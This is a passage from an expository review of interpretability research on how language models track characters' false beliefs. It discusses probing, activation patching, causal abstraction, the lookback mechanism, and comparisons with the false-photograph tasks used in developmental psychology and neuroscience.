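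A shift towards naming the earlier situation could explain part of this, since it would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. DeepSeek's results look like such a shift. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, but the share of scenarios with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%. Mistral's answers must still have depended on what the character saw, because a model that always named the earlier situation would never get both versions right.

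The direction that represents only the character's belief made no useful difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have overpowered it. It is also possible that the model does not use the belief signal to answer.

### Model size, training and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the method to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the same stories but read the residual stream instead of individual heads.

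Probes could read whether the statement was true from the early layers of nearly every model, with 95% accuracy even for the smallest Pythia. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, and probes read it more accurately from larger models. Accuracy was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think the difference between these two models is probably due to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

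Further training on instructions and human preferences also helped, especially in small models. At each model's best layer, it raised Llama-2's accuracy on the character's belief by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that left the correct answer the same. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant second statement, generally lowered the probes' accuracy on the character's belief. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to. Probes for the truth stayed accurate throughout. Only stating the character's initial belief helped, but in the false-belief stories this puts the answer in the text.

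Bortoletto and colleagues also changed models' answers without using a probe. They averaged the difference between a model's activations after correct and incorrect statements of belief, then added it to the activations while the model answered questions. This raised the share of scenarios in which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%. Accuracy also rose on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. The researchers took this as a sign that the method does no harm elsewhere, but it also suggests that the method may favour correct answers in general instead of improving reasoning about other people's beliefs.

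### Other explanations for an accurate probe

As with Matiisen and colleagues' landmark agents, a successful probe shows at most that the network has made information in its input easier to read. Researchers can measure this by training the same probe on the input, for instance on counts of the words in each story, and comparing the accuracies. An early layer can serve as a rough substitute for the input. By that standard, the models Bortoletto and colleagues studied made the character's belief easier to read, since probe accuracy rose in the middle layers.

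The probe may also do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's success depends on its own abilities as well as on its material. Their control is to give every word a fixed random label, so that "walk", for example, has the same arbitrary label wherever it appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. They define

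selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the probe did not simply memorise. But a high control score doesn't necessarily show that the probe is unusually powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that activations may make each word easy to identify, in which case even a simple probe can learn the random labels.

Bortoletto and colleagues instead shuffled the labels across examples, and their probes' accuracy fell to chance. This is a weaker control because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to held-out examples, so almost any probe would fail. In a more informative control, they compressed the activations to far fewer numbers before training the probes, which left less room to fit accidental patterns. The probes still kept most of their accuracy.

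The same problem makes it hard to compare a probe with a model's own answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in four of five cases, probes estimated hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's cards, more accurately than the models did when asked. The paper concludes that poor inference may not be the main reason the models play badly. But the researchers trained the probes on the right answers, so part of the inference may take place in the probes.

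Labels can also correlate with the wording. In most of the examples Zhu and colleagues print, the unexpected event is bad news, such as a monkey eating the mangoes, a wave surge damaging the coral, or flowers wilting overnight. The true statement is therefore usually the gloomier one, and a probe might identify it without using the rest of the story. Shuffling the labels would not expose this cue, because it also breaks the link between labels and wording.

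The remedy is to counterbalance the stories so that each cue appears equally often with each label. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) wrote short texts in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of the colours. They varied who painted last. In 87% of cases, the model Qwen2.5-3B gave the colour the observer had seen, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on the order, a reliance on recency that the overall score does not show.

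How researchers split the stories into training and test data also affects a probe's score. In both studies of Noor's story, some early-layer probes scored below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues' code raises such scores to 50%. One possible cause is that versions of the same story ended up in both sets. A linear rule based on what the statement describes and what Noor saw can fit at most three of the table's four rows, so a probe that fits three in training will get the fourth wrong.

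In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) train probes to read, among other things, whether a person acted intentionally and whether they knew or should have foreseen the outcome. In one story, a general orders a strike on an empty building without knowing that cleaners are inside, but the soldiers carrying out the order do know. Each probe trains on seven types of scenario and is tested on an eighth. This division is safer because the probe cannot succeed by recognising a familiar type. The probes could read some of these properties.

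### When a readable signal represents a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for saying that a language model has a belief of its own: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The requirements need some adjustment for beliefs that a model attributes to someone else, because the model may represent Noor's belief correctly even though the belief is false.

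A signal for a model's own beliefs is accurate if it matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer, while a signal for Noor's beliefs has to match what she would think given what she has seen and heard. Accuracy on one set of examples isn't enough, because other properties may coincide with belief there. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes for truth that scored over 80% on simple facts but only 40% to 60% once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In Noor's story, her false belief coincides with what was in the pitcher earlier. A better test would include a false belief that was never true, such as one she would form if someone lied to her that the pitcher contained soy milk.

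Coherence requires the signal to stay the same when a sentence is reworded and to change appropriately when it is negated. This is harder to apply to other people's beliefs. Noor may believe that the pitcher does not contain oat milk, or, if she has never looked at it, she may have no belief either way. A "no" in the table's third column could mean either. Noor might also hold contradictory beliefs, and an accurate model of her would have to include the contradiction, so the requirement applies to how the model keeps track of her beliefs, not to the beliefs themselves. OLMo 2 did poorly by this standard, since Rivière and colleagues found that its answers about what Marta knew shifted with what David knew.

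Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across topics. For beliefs attributed to characters, it should also work across different characters and different ways of forming a belief. Zhu and colleagues' results are partly encouraging. When they trained new probes on ToMi, largely the same attention heads were informative (the correlation in accuracy was 0.86), but the new probes' directions were only moderately similar to the original ones. Their probes also followed only one character in each story, so the results do not show whether the model could keep two characters' false beliefs separate.

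It is difficult to test whether a language model uses a belief, according to Herrmann and Levinstein, because we don't know how the model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output. For example, it could use an accurate belief either to inform someone or to deceive them. Beliefs that the model attributes to other people allow a more specific test. Changing the signal for Noor's belief from oat milk to almond milk should change the model's answers about what she thinks and does, but not its answer about what is in the pitcher.

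If the model relies on a signal for Noor's belief, that signal should also be wrong when the model answers incorrectly because it has misjudged what she believes. Mistral answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, yet a probe could read the character's belief from one of its heads in 76% of false-belief cases. The two tasks used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that either Mistral often failed to use information it had or the probe computed something that Mistral did not.

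Steele and colleagues give a clearer example of information that is present but does not control the answer. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe trained on the activations at each colour word could classify perfectly whether the word described Anna's belief or reality, while probes trained on shuffled labels were near chance. The researchers then looked for the part of the same activations that determines which colour the model names. Changing this part affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so it did not separate the two. Finding where the model does separate them requires interventions such as activation patching.

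## Finding the mechanism by intervening on it

Zhu and colleagues pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction to test whether the model uses the beliefs that the probe can read. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, instead copies in activations that the same network produced on a different input.

Suppose a language model is given two Sally-Anne stories. In the first, Sally leaves before Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, and the model answers that Sally will look in the basket. In the second, Sally watches the move, and the model answers "box". A researcher saves the activations from the second run, then runs the first story again and replaces the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. The later layers then compute from a mix of the two runs. If the model now answers "box", the copied activations affect the answer. Repeating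 the swap at each token and layer shows which activations have this effect.

The map does not show whether the swap copied Sally's belief, the fact that she saw the move, or just the word "box", ready for output.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Using different locations in the two stories can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the marble in the second story moves from a cupboard to a drawer while Sally watches. If the copied activations encode where she thinks the marble is, the model should answer "drawer" for the first story. If they encode only that she saw the move, it should answer "box". The model gave that answer in neither run before the swap.

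Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general method. Researchers write down an algorithm that might solve the task, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and make the same swap in both. If the match is right, the altered network and the altered algorithm should give the same answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this to explain what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a particular computation. Their condition is

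τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network's activations and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm's variables. Run gives the resulting values, and τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result should give the same values as changing the algorithm directly.

Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

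### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They built a dataset, CausalToM, by filling templates with different names, containers and contents. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to output what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character cannot know. Some versions also state whether each character could see what the other did.

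The model answered 95% of the questions correctly without these extra sentences and 92% with them. Many smaller models could not do the task (Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 8.5%). Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

In the proposed algorithm, the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The model then uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback.

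A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket. One copy of the ticket, the address, stays with the item that someone will want later, the payload. Another copy, the pointer, goes to the place in the text where the model will need the item. An attention head at that place computes a query q from the pointer and compares it with a key k computed from each address:

attention to an earlier token ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

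Here d is the number of entries in each of q and k. If q · k / √d is 6 for the matching token and 0 for the only other candidate, the matching token gets 99.8% of the attention, and the head copies that token's payload forward.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. After reading the story, the model has stored the following:

| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| "beer" | Character 1, container 1 | Drink 1 |
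| "coffee" | Character 2, container 2 | Drink 2 |

The question puts the pointer "character 2, container 2" at the end of the prompt. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves the payload "drink 2". In the answer lookback, "drink 2" becomes the pointer and leads back to the second drink, where the payload is the word "coffee". If the question had been what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer would have been "character 2, container 1", which matches neither address, and the right answer would be "unknown".

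Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to work this way because it processes the story before the question, which makes storing facts under labels more useful than working out every possible answer in advance.

### A swap that produces a third answer

The most informative experiment tests the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, so the right answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original story. What the model should say depends on what those activations hold:

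- If they hold the word for the answer, the model should say "tea".
- If they hold a reference to Carla and her cup by name, it should still say "coffee", because that is what her cup contains in the original story.
- If they hold the ordering ID "drink 1", it should say "beer".

When the researchers made the swap at any layer between 34 and 52, the model said "beer". Beer was not the answer in either run, and the second story does not mention it. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to carry a reference to the drink's position for about 18 layers and retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. This is strong evidence for the algorithm because the unusual result follows from it and not from the simpler explanations.

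Other swaps tested the earlier steps:

| What the researchers swapped | Layers with the predicted effect | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs at the characters and containers, with the drink tokens frozen | 20–34 | "beer" |
| Address and payload at the drinks | 33–38 | "beer" |
| Pointer at the end of the prompt | 34–52 | "beer" |
| Answer at the end of the prompt | After 56 | "tea" |

For the second row, the two stories contained the same sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in one story with those at the same words in the other. Since the words were the same, only information about their context could have changed the answer.

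The first row includes a control in which the researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and containers but let the model recompute the drink tokens. The answer mostly stayed the same. The algorithm predicts this, because the swap changes the address and the pointer together and they still match. The answer changed reliably only when the researchers also froze the drink tokens, which left the old addresses in place.

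Replacing all the activations at a token is a blunt intervention, because it also moves information that has nothing to do with the algorithm. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a few directions in the residual stream and swapped only those:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o is the original activation vector, h_c is the vector from the other story, I is the identity matrix and W projects onto the selected directions. Swapping only these directions at the end of the prompt also produced "beer" and "tea" at the expected layers.

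### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, in which it assigns a label called a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. Later tokens carry a copy of that label, which the model uses to retrieve information about the character being watched.

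They tested this with pairs of stories in which Bob either could or could not see Carla, checking whether swapping activations between the stories changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In between, only swapping both together worked. A lookback explains this, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

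It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. When the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, performance fell in a way that suggests the payload is the observed character's ordering ID. They call this speculation because stories with two characters cannot settle it.

### Other models and stories

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same patterns when the researchers swapped whole activation vectors. The researchers did not repeat the tests on selected directions in these models because of the compute required. They also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer when no character saw another, and Qwen used the same two lookbacks to do so. None could answer consistently when some characters could see others, so the researchers did not look for a mechanism in those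 stories.

BigToM, the dataset that includes Noor and her oat milk, is a harder test because its stories are more varied. In one swap, the original story's answer was "almond milk", the second of its two possible answers. The researchers copied in activations from an unrelated story whose answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two. When they did this between layers 33 and 51, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered "oat milk", the original story's first option. The copied activations had apparently carried over a reference to "the first one".

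This is only preliminary evidence that the mechanism generalises, because several of the tests could not be run on BigToM, whose stories often stop making sense when one element changes. The directions that held the pointer also differed greatly between BigToM and CausalToM. The model may use the same kind of pointer in both but store it differently, so a tool built to read or edit the pointer in one set of stories might fail in the other.

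### Separating belief from reality

In CausalToM's stories, nothing changes after a character acts, so no character holds a false belief; each either knows what a container holds or doesn't. Steele and colleagues studied the harder case in which a belief conflicts with the facts, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They use "value slot" to mean the part of the residual stream that controls which colour the model names.

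The researchers found the mechanism with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a small set of directions in the model's activations that changes the model's answer when the values along them are swapped between prompts. A set trained on questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in three model families. The researchers then found a second set of directions, at the end of the question, that separates belief from reality. They call this set a router.

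The test resembles the swap that produced "beer". If the text ends with "The cup is", the model normally continues with "red". The researchers took the router's activations from a text in which someone holds a belief about a different object in a third colour, such as green, and copied them into the model as it processed the original text. If the swap carried a colour, the model would output "green". In every case it output "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. Swapping a separate router for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router could perform much of the other's function.

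The models also use these routers in ordinary runs. When the researchers removed the belief router's directions from OLMo-2-7B without copying anything in, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. However, one control failed in Qwen models. Copying the belief router into a question that was already about belief partly disrupted the answer, probably because the copied activations differed slightly from those the model normally produces.

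The work fits with lookbacks in one respect. When the text said only what a character saw and the model had to infer the belief, changing who the observer saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, this change almost never affected the answer. The model largely used the same value slot for both kinds of belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that a lookback fills the slot when the model must infer a belief, and that a stated belief goes in directly. They based this on changes to the text and did not trace the attention heads involved.

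It is also unclear how the router relates to the pointers. Prakash and colleagues' pointer specifies which item to fetch, while the router indicates whether the question is about belief or reality. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to the pointer side of a lookback, but showing this would require testing how it affects the match between queries and keys. In both accounts, the model stores facts from the text and selects among them when it is asked a question. Neither group found a permanent record of Anna's belief that the model reads out.

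### Heads that favour beliefs or facts

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system of the same name that proposes hypotheses about how other models work and runs the experiments itself. The system studied cases where a stated belief conflicts with something a model learned in training. In one prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The model then has to say either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

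In Pythia-1B, one attention head in layer 4 mattered most for questions about James's belief. When Mechanist set this head's output to zero, accuracy on these questions fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual questions stayed at 71%. Removing three heads in later layers had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raising accuracy on belief questions to 100%. Neither change made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and removing random heads had little effect.

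Pythia's makers released copies of the model saved during training, so Mechanist could trace when these heads became important. The model could report stated beliefs well by step 2,000 of 143,000. Its ability to keep to the facts despite a conflicting belief developed later and more gradually. In both cases, removing the relevant heads did more damage as the ability developed. Mechanist found similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo. Strengthening the appropriate heads for each question improved Pythia-1B's accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

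These heads may have little to do with working out what anyone believes. "Los Angeles" is the only candidate in the prompt, so a model can answer the belief question by copying it. The number of candidates made a large difference when Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. The Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues tested were also at chance when they had to infer a false belief. The head in layer 4 is therefore more likely to copy a stated belief than to track what James has seen.

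On that reading, the finding is compatible with lookbacks, since it concerns the stated beliefs that Steele and colleagues say need no lookback. It also agrees with their finding that belief and reality depend on separable parts of the network. But Mechanist removed heads instead of swapping information between runs, so its results show which heads the model depends on, but not what information those heads carry.

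### Damaging a tiny share of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They estimated how strongly each weight affected performance on false-belief stories and their controls. They then took the most sensitive weights, excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and set the rest to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights this way lowered its scores, while random changes did not.

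The test had eight kinds of story. Only two involved a false belief, one about a mislabelled container and the other about a moved object. The table gives scores before and after the change for five of the fifteen models.

| Model | False belief about contents | False belief about location | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% → 32% | 48% → 20% | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% → 96% | 68% → 64% | 61% → 52% |
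| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 25% | 43% → 13% | 67% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% → 55% | 11% → 13% | 38% → 38% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74% → 73% | 61% → 63% | 62% → 63% |

The damage extended beyond false beliefs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at one of the two false-belief tasks while its average score fell, so the loss came mainly from stories in which the character's belief was true. Most of the altered models also did worse at repeating a passage and on a test of general knowledge. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported the result from whichever amount of change lowered the score most, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

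The researchers trace the damage to how these models track word order. All the models except Jamba rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. The sensitive weights mostly affected the parts of the queries and keys where activity was strongest. Changing these weights also weakened attention heads' common pattern of placing spare attention on the first token, and some of that attention then went to the wrong words.

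A lookback depends on queries matching the right keys, so this kind of damage could well break it, but it could equally break most other things a transformer does with text. The study is therefore compatible with lookbacks but doesn't specifically support them.

### How far the lookback result reaches

The evidence for lookbacks comes mainly from very short stories with a fixed structure. Each character appears once and does one thing, so "first" and "second" are enough to identify everything. In a novel or a group chat, people come and go and change their minds, so it is unclear what an ordering ID would refer to. All three models failed when the stories had three characters who could sometimes see one another, which suggests that the mechanism may break down quickly as stories get more complex, or that the models need a different one.

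The prompts also gave the model the rules that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that it should answer "unknown" otherwise. The results show how a model applies these rules when it is given them, but it may not apply them unprompted.

Choosing only cases that the model answers correctly makes the swaps easier to interpret, since it is hard to say what a swap should do if the model was already wrong. But this choice leaves the errors unexplained. The model might have assigned the wrong ID during a lookback, attended to the wrong token, or used another method.

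In these experiments, the model answers straight after the question. A reasoning model might first write "Carla did not see the bottle" and then use that sentence instead of going back to the story. None of these studies tested this case. Such experiments also require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run them only on models with downloadable weights.

### When several explanations pass the same test

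Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a graph of components and their effects on one another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single circuit or algorithm. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm could check for "either, but not both", and another for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

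The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in an average of 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement each one. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

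Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. A language model performs far more tasks than that, so it may have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

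Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The accuracy came from the translation, which can solve the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

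This problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear translations, such as choosing a set of directions in the residual stream. Both Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues did this. But this limit assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. Loosening the limit could reveal variables that a linear method misses, but it could also produce meaningless matches, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how far to loosen it. However, as the language models learned the task, simpler translations became enough for a perfect match.

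Many of Prakash and colleagues' swaps replaced all the activations at a token without a fitted translation, so a flexible fit cannot explain why the model output "beer". A related concern is that a swap might activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Steele and colleagues tested this by removing the router from ordinary runs. This destroyed the ability, so the models must depend on the removed directions, or on something that overlaps with them.

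None of this rules out a rival algorithm that predicts the same results. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter for predicting and controlling a network, since several explanations can be equally useful for that. People who want to know what the network actually computes need stricter tests, such as accounting for every part that an explanation leaves out. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to approach which matches to accept is to ask how well an explanation generalises and predicts.

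By that standard, some parts of the lookback account are better supported than others. One of the better-supported claims is that Llama-3-70B-Instruct refers to the drink by its position before it retrieves the word. This claim predicted an unexpected answer, and it held up in two other models and in unrelated stories. The full sequence of three lookbacks is less well supported, because the contents of the visibility payload are still a guess and a different algorithm that also uses positions might pass the same tests.

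## Whether the mechanism is about minds at all

Lookbacks let a language model retrieve what a character believes is in a cup, but the same steps could retrieve what an old photograph shows. A model may therefore answer questions about beliefs using a mechanism that works for anything that can be out of date. Psychologists faced this problem first when studying children and then when studying the human brain. Researchers now use the psychologists' usual control, the outdated photograph, to test language models too.

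### The false-photograph task

Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, investigated why three-year-olds fail false-belief tests. Some psychologists thought that young children do not yet understand how minds form beliefs. If that were the whole problem, the children should pass a similar test about a photograph, which involves no mind.

The children first practised with a Polaroid camera. Then they watched one puppet, Bert, put Rubber Duckie on a bed and photograph her. Another puppet, Ernie, then put her back in the bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked where Rubber Duckie was in the picture. Three-year-olds got 46% of these questions right, compared with 54% of questions about false beliefs. Four-year-olds got 67% of the photograph questions right, compared with 89% of the false-belief questions.

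The children may have lost track of which object the camera had acted on. To check, Zaitchik-Samet built a "gizmo", a tube with a rod across it. The child dropped in a toy, pulled out the rod so that the toy fell to the bottom, put the rod back and dropped in another toy, which stuck at the top. Like the camera, the gizmo acted on one object and not the other, but it produced no picture. Three-year-olds correctly said where the toys were 70% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The same children scored 25% on a photograph question, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that young children have trouble with any representation that conflicts with reality, whether or not it is in someone's mind.

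Equal difficulty does not prove that the tasks draw on the same ability. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, also found the two tasks equally hard on average, but a child's score on one only weakly predicted their score on the other. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, argued that the tasks differ in structure. The photograph correctly shows where Rubber Duckie was when Bert took it, so it is not false, whereas a false belief is wrong about where something is now. A signpost that points the wrong way is a closer match to a false belief, and children's scores on a false-sign task do correlate with their scores on false-belief tasks.

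*The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) describes how children with autism have trouble with false-belief tests but often do well with false photographs. This once seemed to favour a separate ability for thinking about minds. However, Perner and Leekam point out that these children also struggle with misleading signals, which, like photographs, have nothing to do with minds.

### Why brain researchers compare beliefs with photographs

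By 2003, several brain imaging studies had found that the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds to stories about false beliefs. The comparison stories described physical events, such as a pot of water boiling dry overnight. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) noted that only the belief stories involved a false representation, so the region might respond to falsehood rather than to minds. They therefore added stories about photographs. In one, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground before the film is developed.

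Seven people took part in both experiments. The researchers used the first to locate the region in each person and the second to measure its response. The signal rose about 1.6% above its resting level for false beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. In a larger group, stories about what people wanted also produced a stronger response than stories about what people looked like. The stories about appearance produced no stronger a response than descriptions of objects. The region therefore seemed to respond to mental states, not just to people or to outdated information.

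A brain scan, like a probe, shows that activity varies with some piece of information, but not that the brain uses that information. Saxe's *Theory of mind neural basis* (2009) reports that studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation implicate the same network of regions as scans do. This evidence is closer to what patching provides, because it shows what happens when a region is disrupted.

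The photograph stories used as a control may be harder than the belief stories. In *False belief vs. false photographs*, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) gave 15 adults the stories that most of these studies use. The participants read the photograph stories more slowly and made the most mistakes when asked what the picture showed. On those questions, people with better working memory were more accurate (r = 0.53). Saxe and Kanwisher had argued that difficulty could not explain the stronger response to belief stories, because people answered them faster. But activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as working memory load rises, so harder photograph stories could produce the same difference by reducing activity in that region. This explanation does not cover the comparison between what people want and how they look, which involves no photographs.

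Mitchell (2008), in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, used the same belief and photograph stories to locate the region in 20 people, then gave them a task with no social content. An arrow pointed to one of two boxes, and a target usually appeared in that box but sometimes in the other. The region's activity also depended on whether the arrow had been misleading, which suggests that the region helps redirect attention. Later imaging has suggested that reasoning about beliefs and redirecting attention involve neighbouring but distinct areas. The case for a specialised region is still reasonable, but less secure than the contrast between beliefs and photographs implies.

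### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues made this comparison inside two language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They added a case that has even less to do with minds, in which a Python program either copies a list or gives the same list a second name (an alias). When the program changes the original list, the copy keeps its old contents, but the alias shows the change.

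| | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the move | Someone photographs it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes | What is `b[1]`? |

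Two more story templates concern dyed hair and a library book. In the hair story, the friend with the up-to-date belief learns about the new colour by telephone, so not all the belief prompts are about seeing.

The researchers patched one attention head at a time, always at the last token of the prompt. They paired prompts with the same right answer to find heads that signal an outdated representation. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first prompt and watch it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second, so "Elm Avenue" is right in both. If a head signals that a representation is outdated, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards "Juniper Lane", which is right in neither. The researchers kept Alice equally well informed in both prompts and swapped the locations to find heads that fetch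 the answer.

They measured each head's effect in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

effect = (logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer, after patching) − (the same difference before patching)

In Qwen, the main heads that signal divergence (a mismatch between a representation and the world) are in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetch the answer are in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects across all 1,920 heads correlate only weakly (r = 0.21). When Alice's knowledge and the right answer both changed, the sum of the two patterns closely predicted the new one (r = 0.98), better than either pattern alone (0.81 and 0.72). Shuffling the heads within each layer never gave a correlation above about 0.45, so the match does not come only from which layers are active. Gemma showed a similar split between the two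 functions, and the sum fitted just as well (r = 0.99).

The divergence heads were largely the same for all three kinds of prompt. In Qwen, the patterns of effects correlated at 0.87 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The pattern for beliefs was thus closer to the one for Python lists than to the one for photographs, even though psychologists had chosen photographs as the close match. In Gemma, the researchers patched heads only for the stories, and the belief and photograph stories again involved overlapping heads.

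### Steering beliefs with photographs

Two tasks can involve the same heads without those heads carrying the same signal. Sahin and colleagues therefore tested whether a signal taken from one task would work in another. They chose 22 of Qwen's divergence heads by their effect on belief questions. For each head, they calculated the average difference between its outputs on up-to-date and out-of-date prompts, then added this difference while the model answered:

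new output = old output ± size of the difference in the target task × direction of the difference in the source task

The sign of the effect depended on whether the prompt was out of date to begin with. On belief questions, a direction taken from photographs shifted the model towards the opposite answer by 23.2 logits more than a random direction did. A direction taken from beliefs shifted it by 20.9, and one from code by 15.6. Each logit multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7, so these are very large effects. The photograph direction had the largest effect, even though the belief direction should have had an advantage because the researchers calculated it from the same prompts they tested it on. Shuffling the directions among the 22 heads almost eliminated the effect.

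Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Task tested | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
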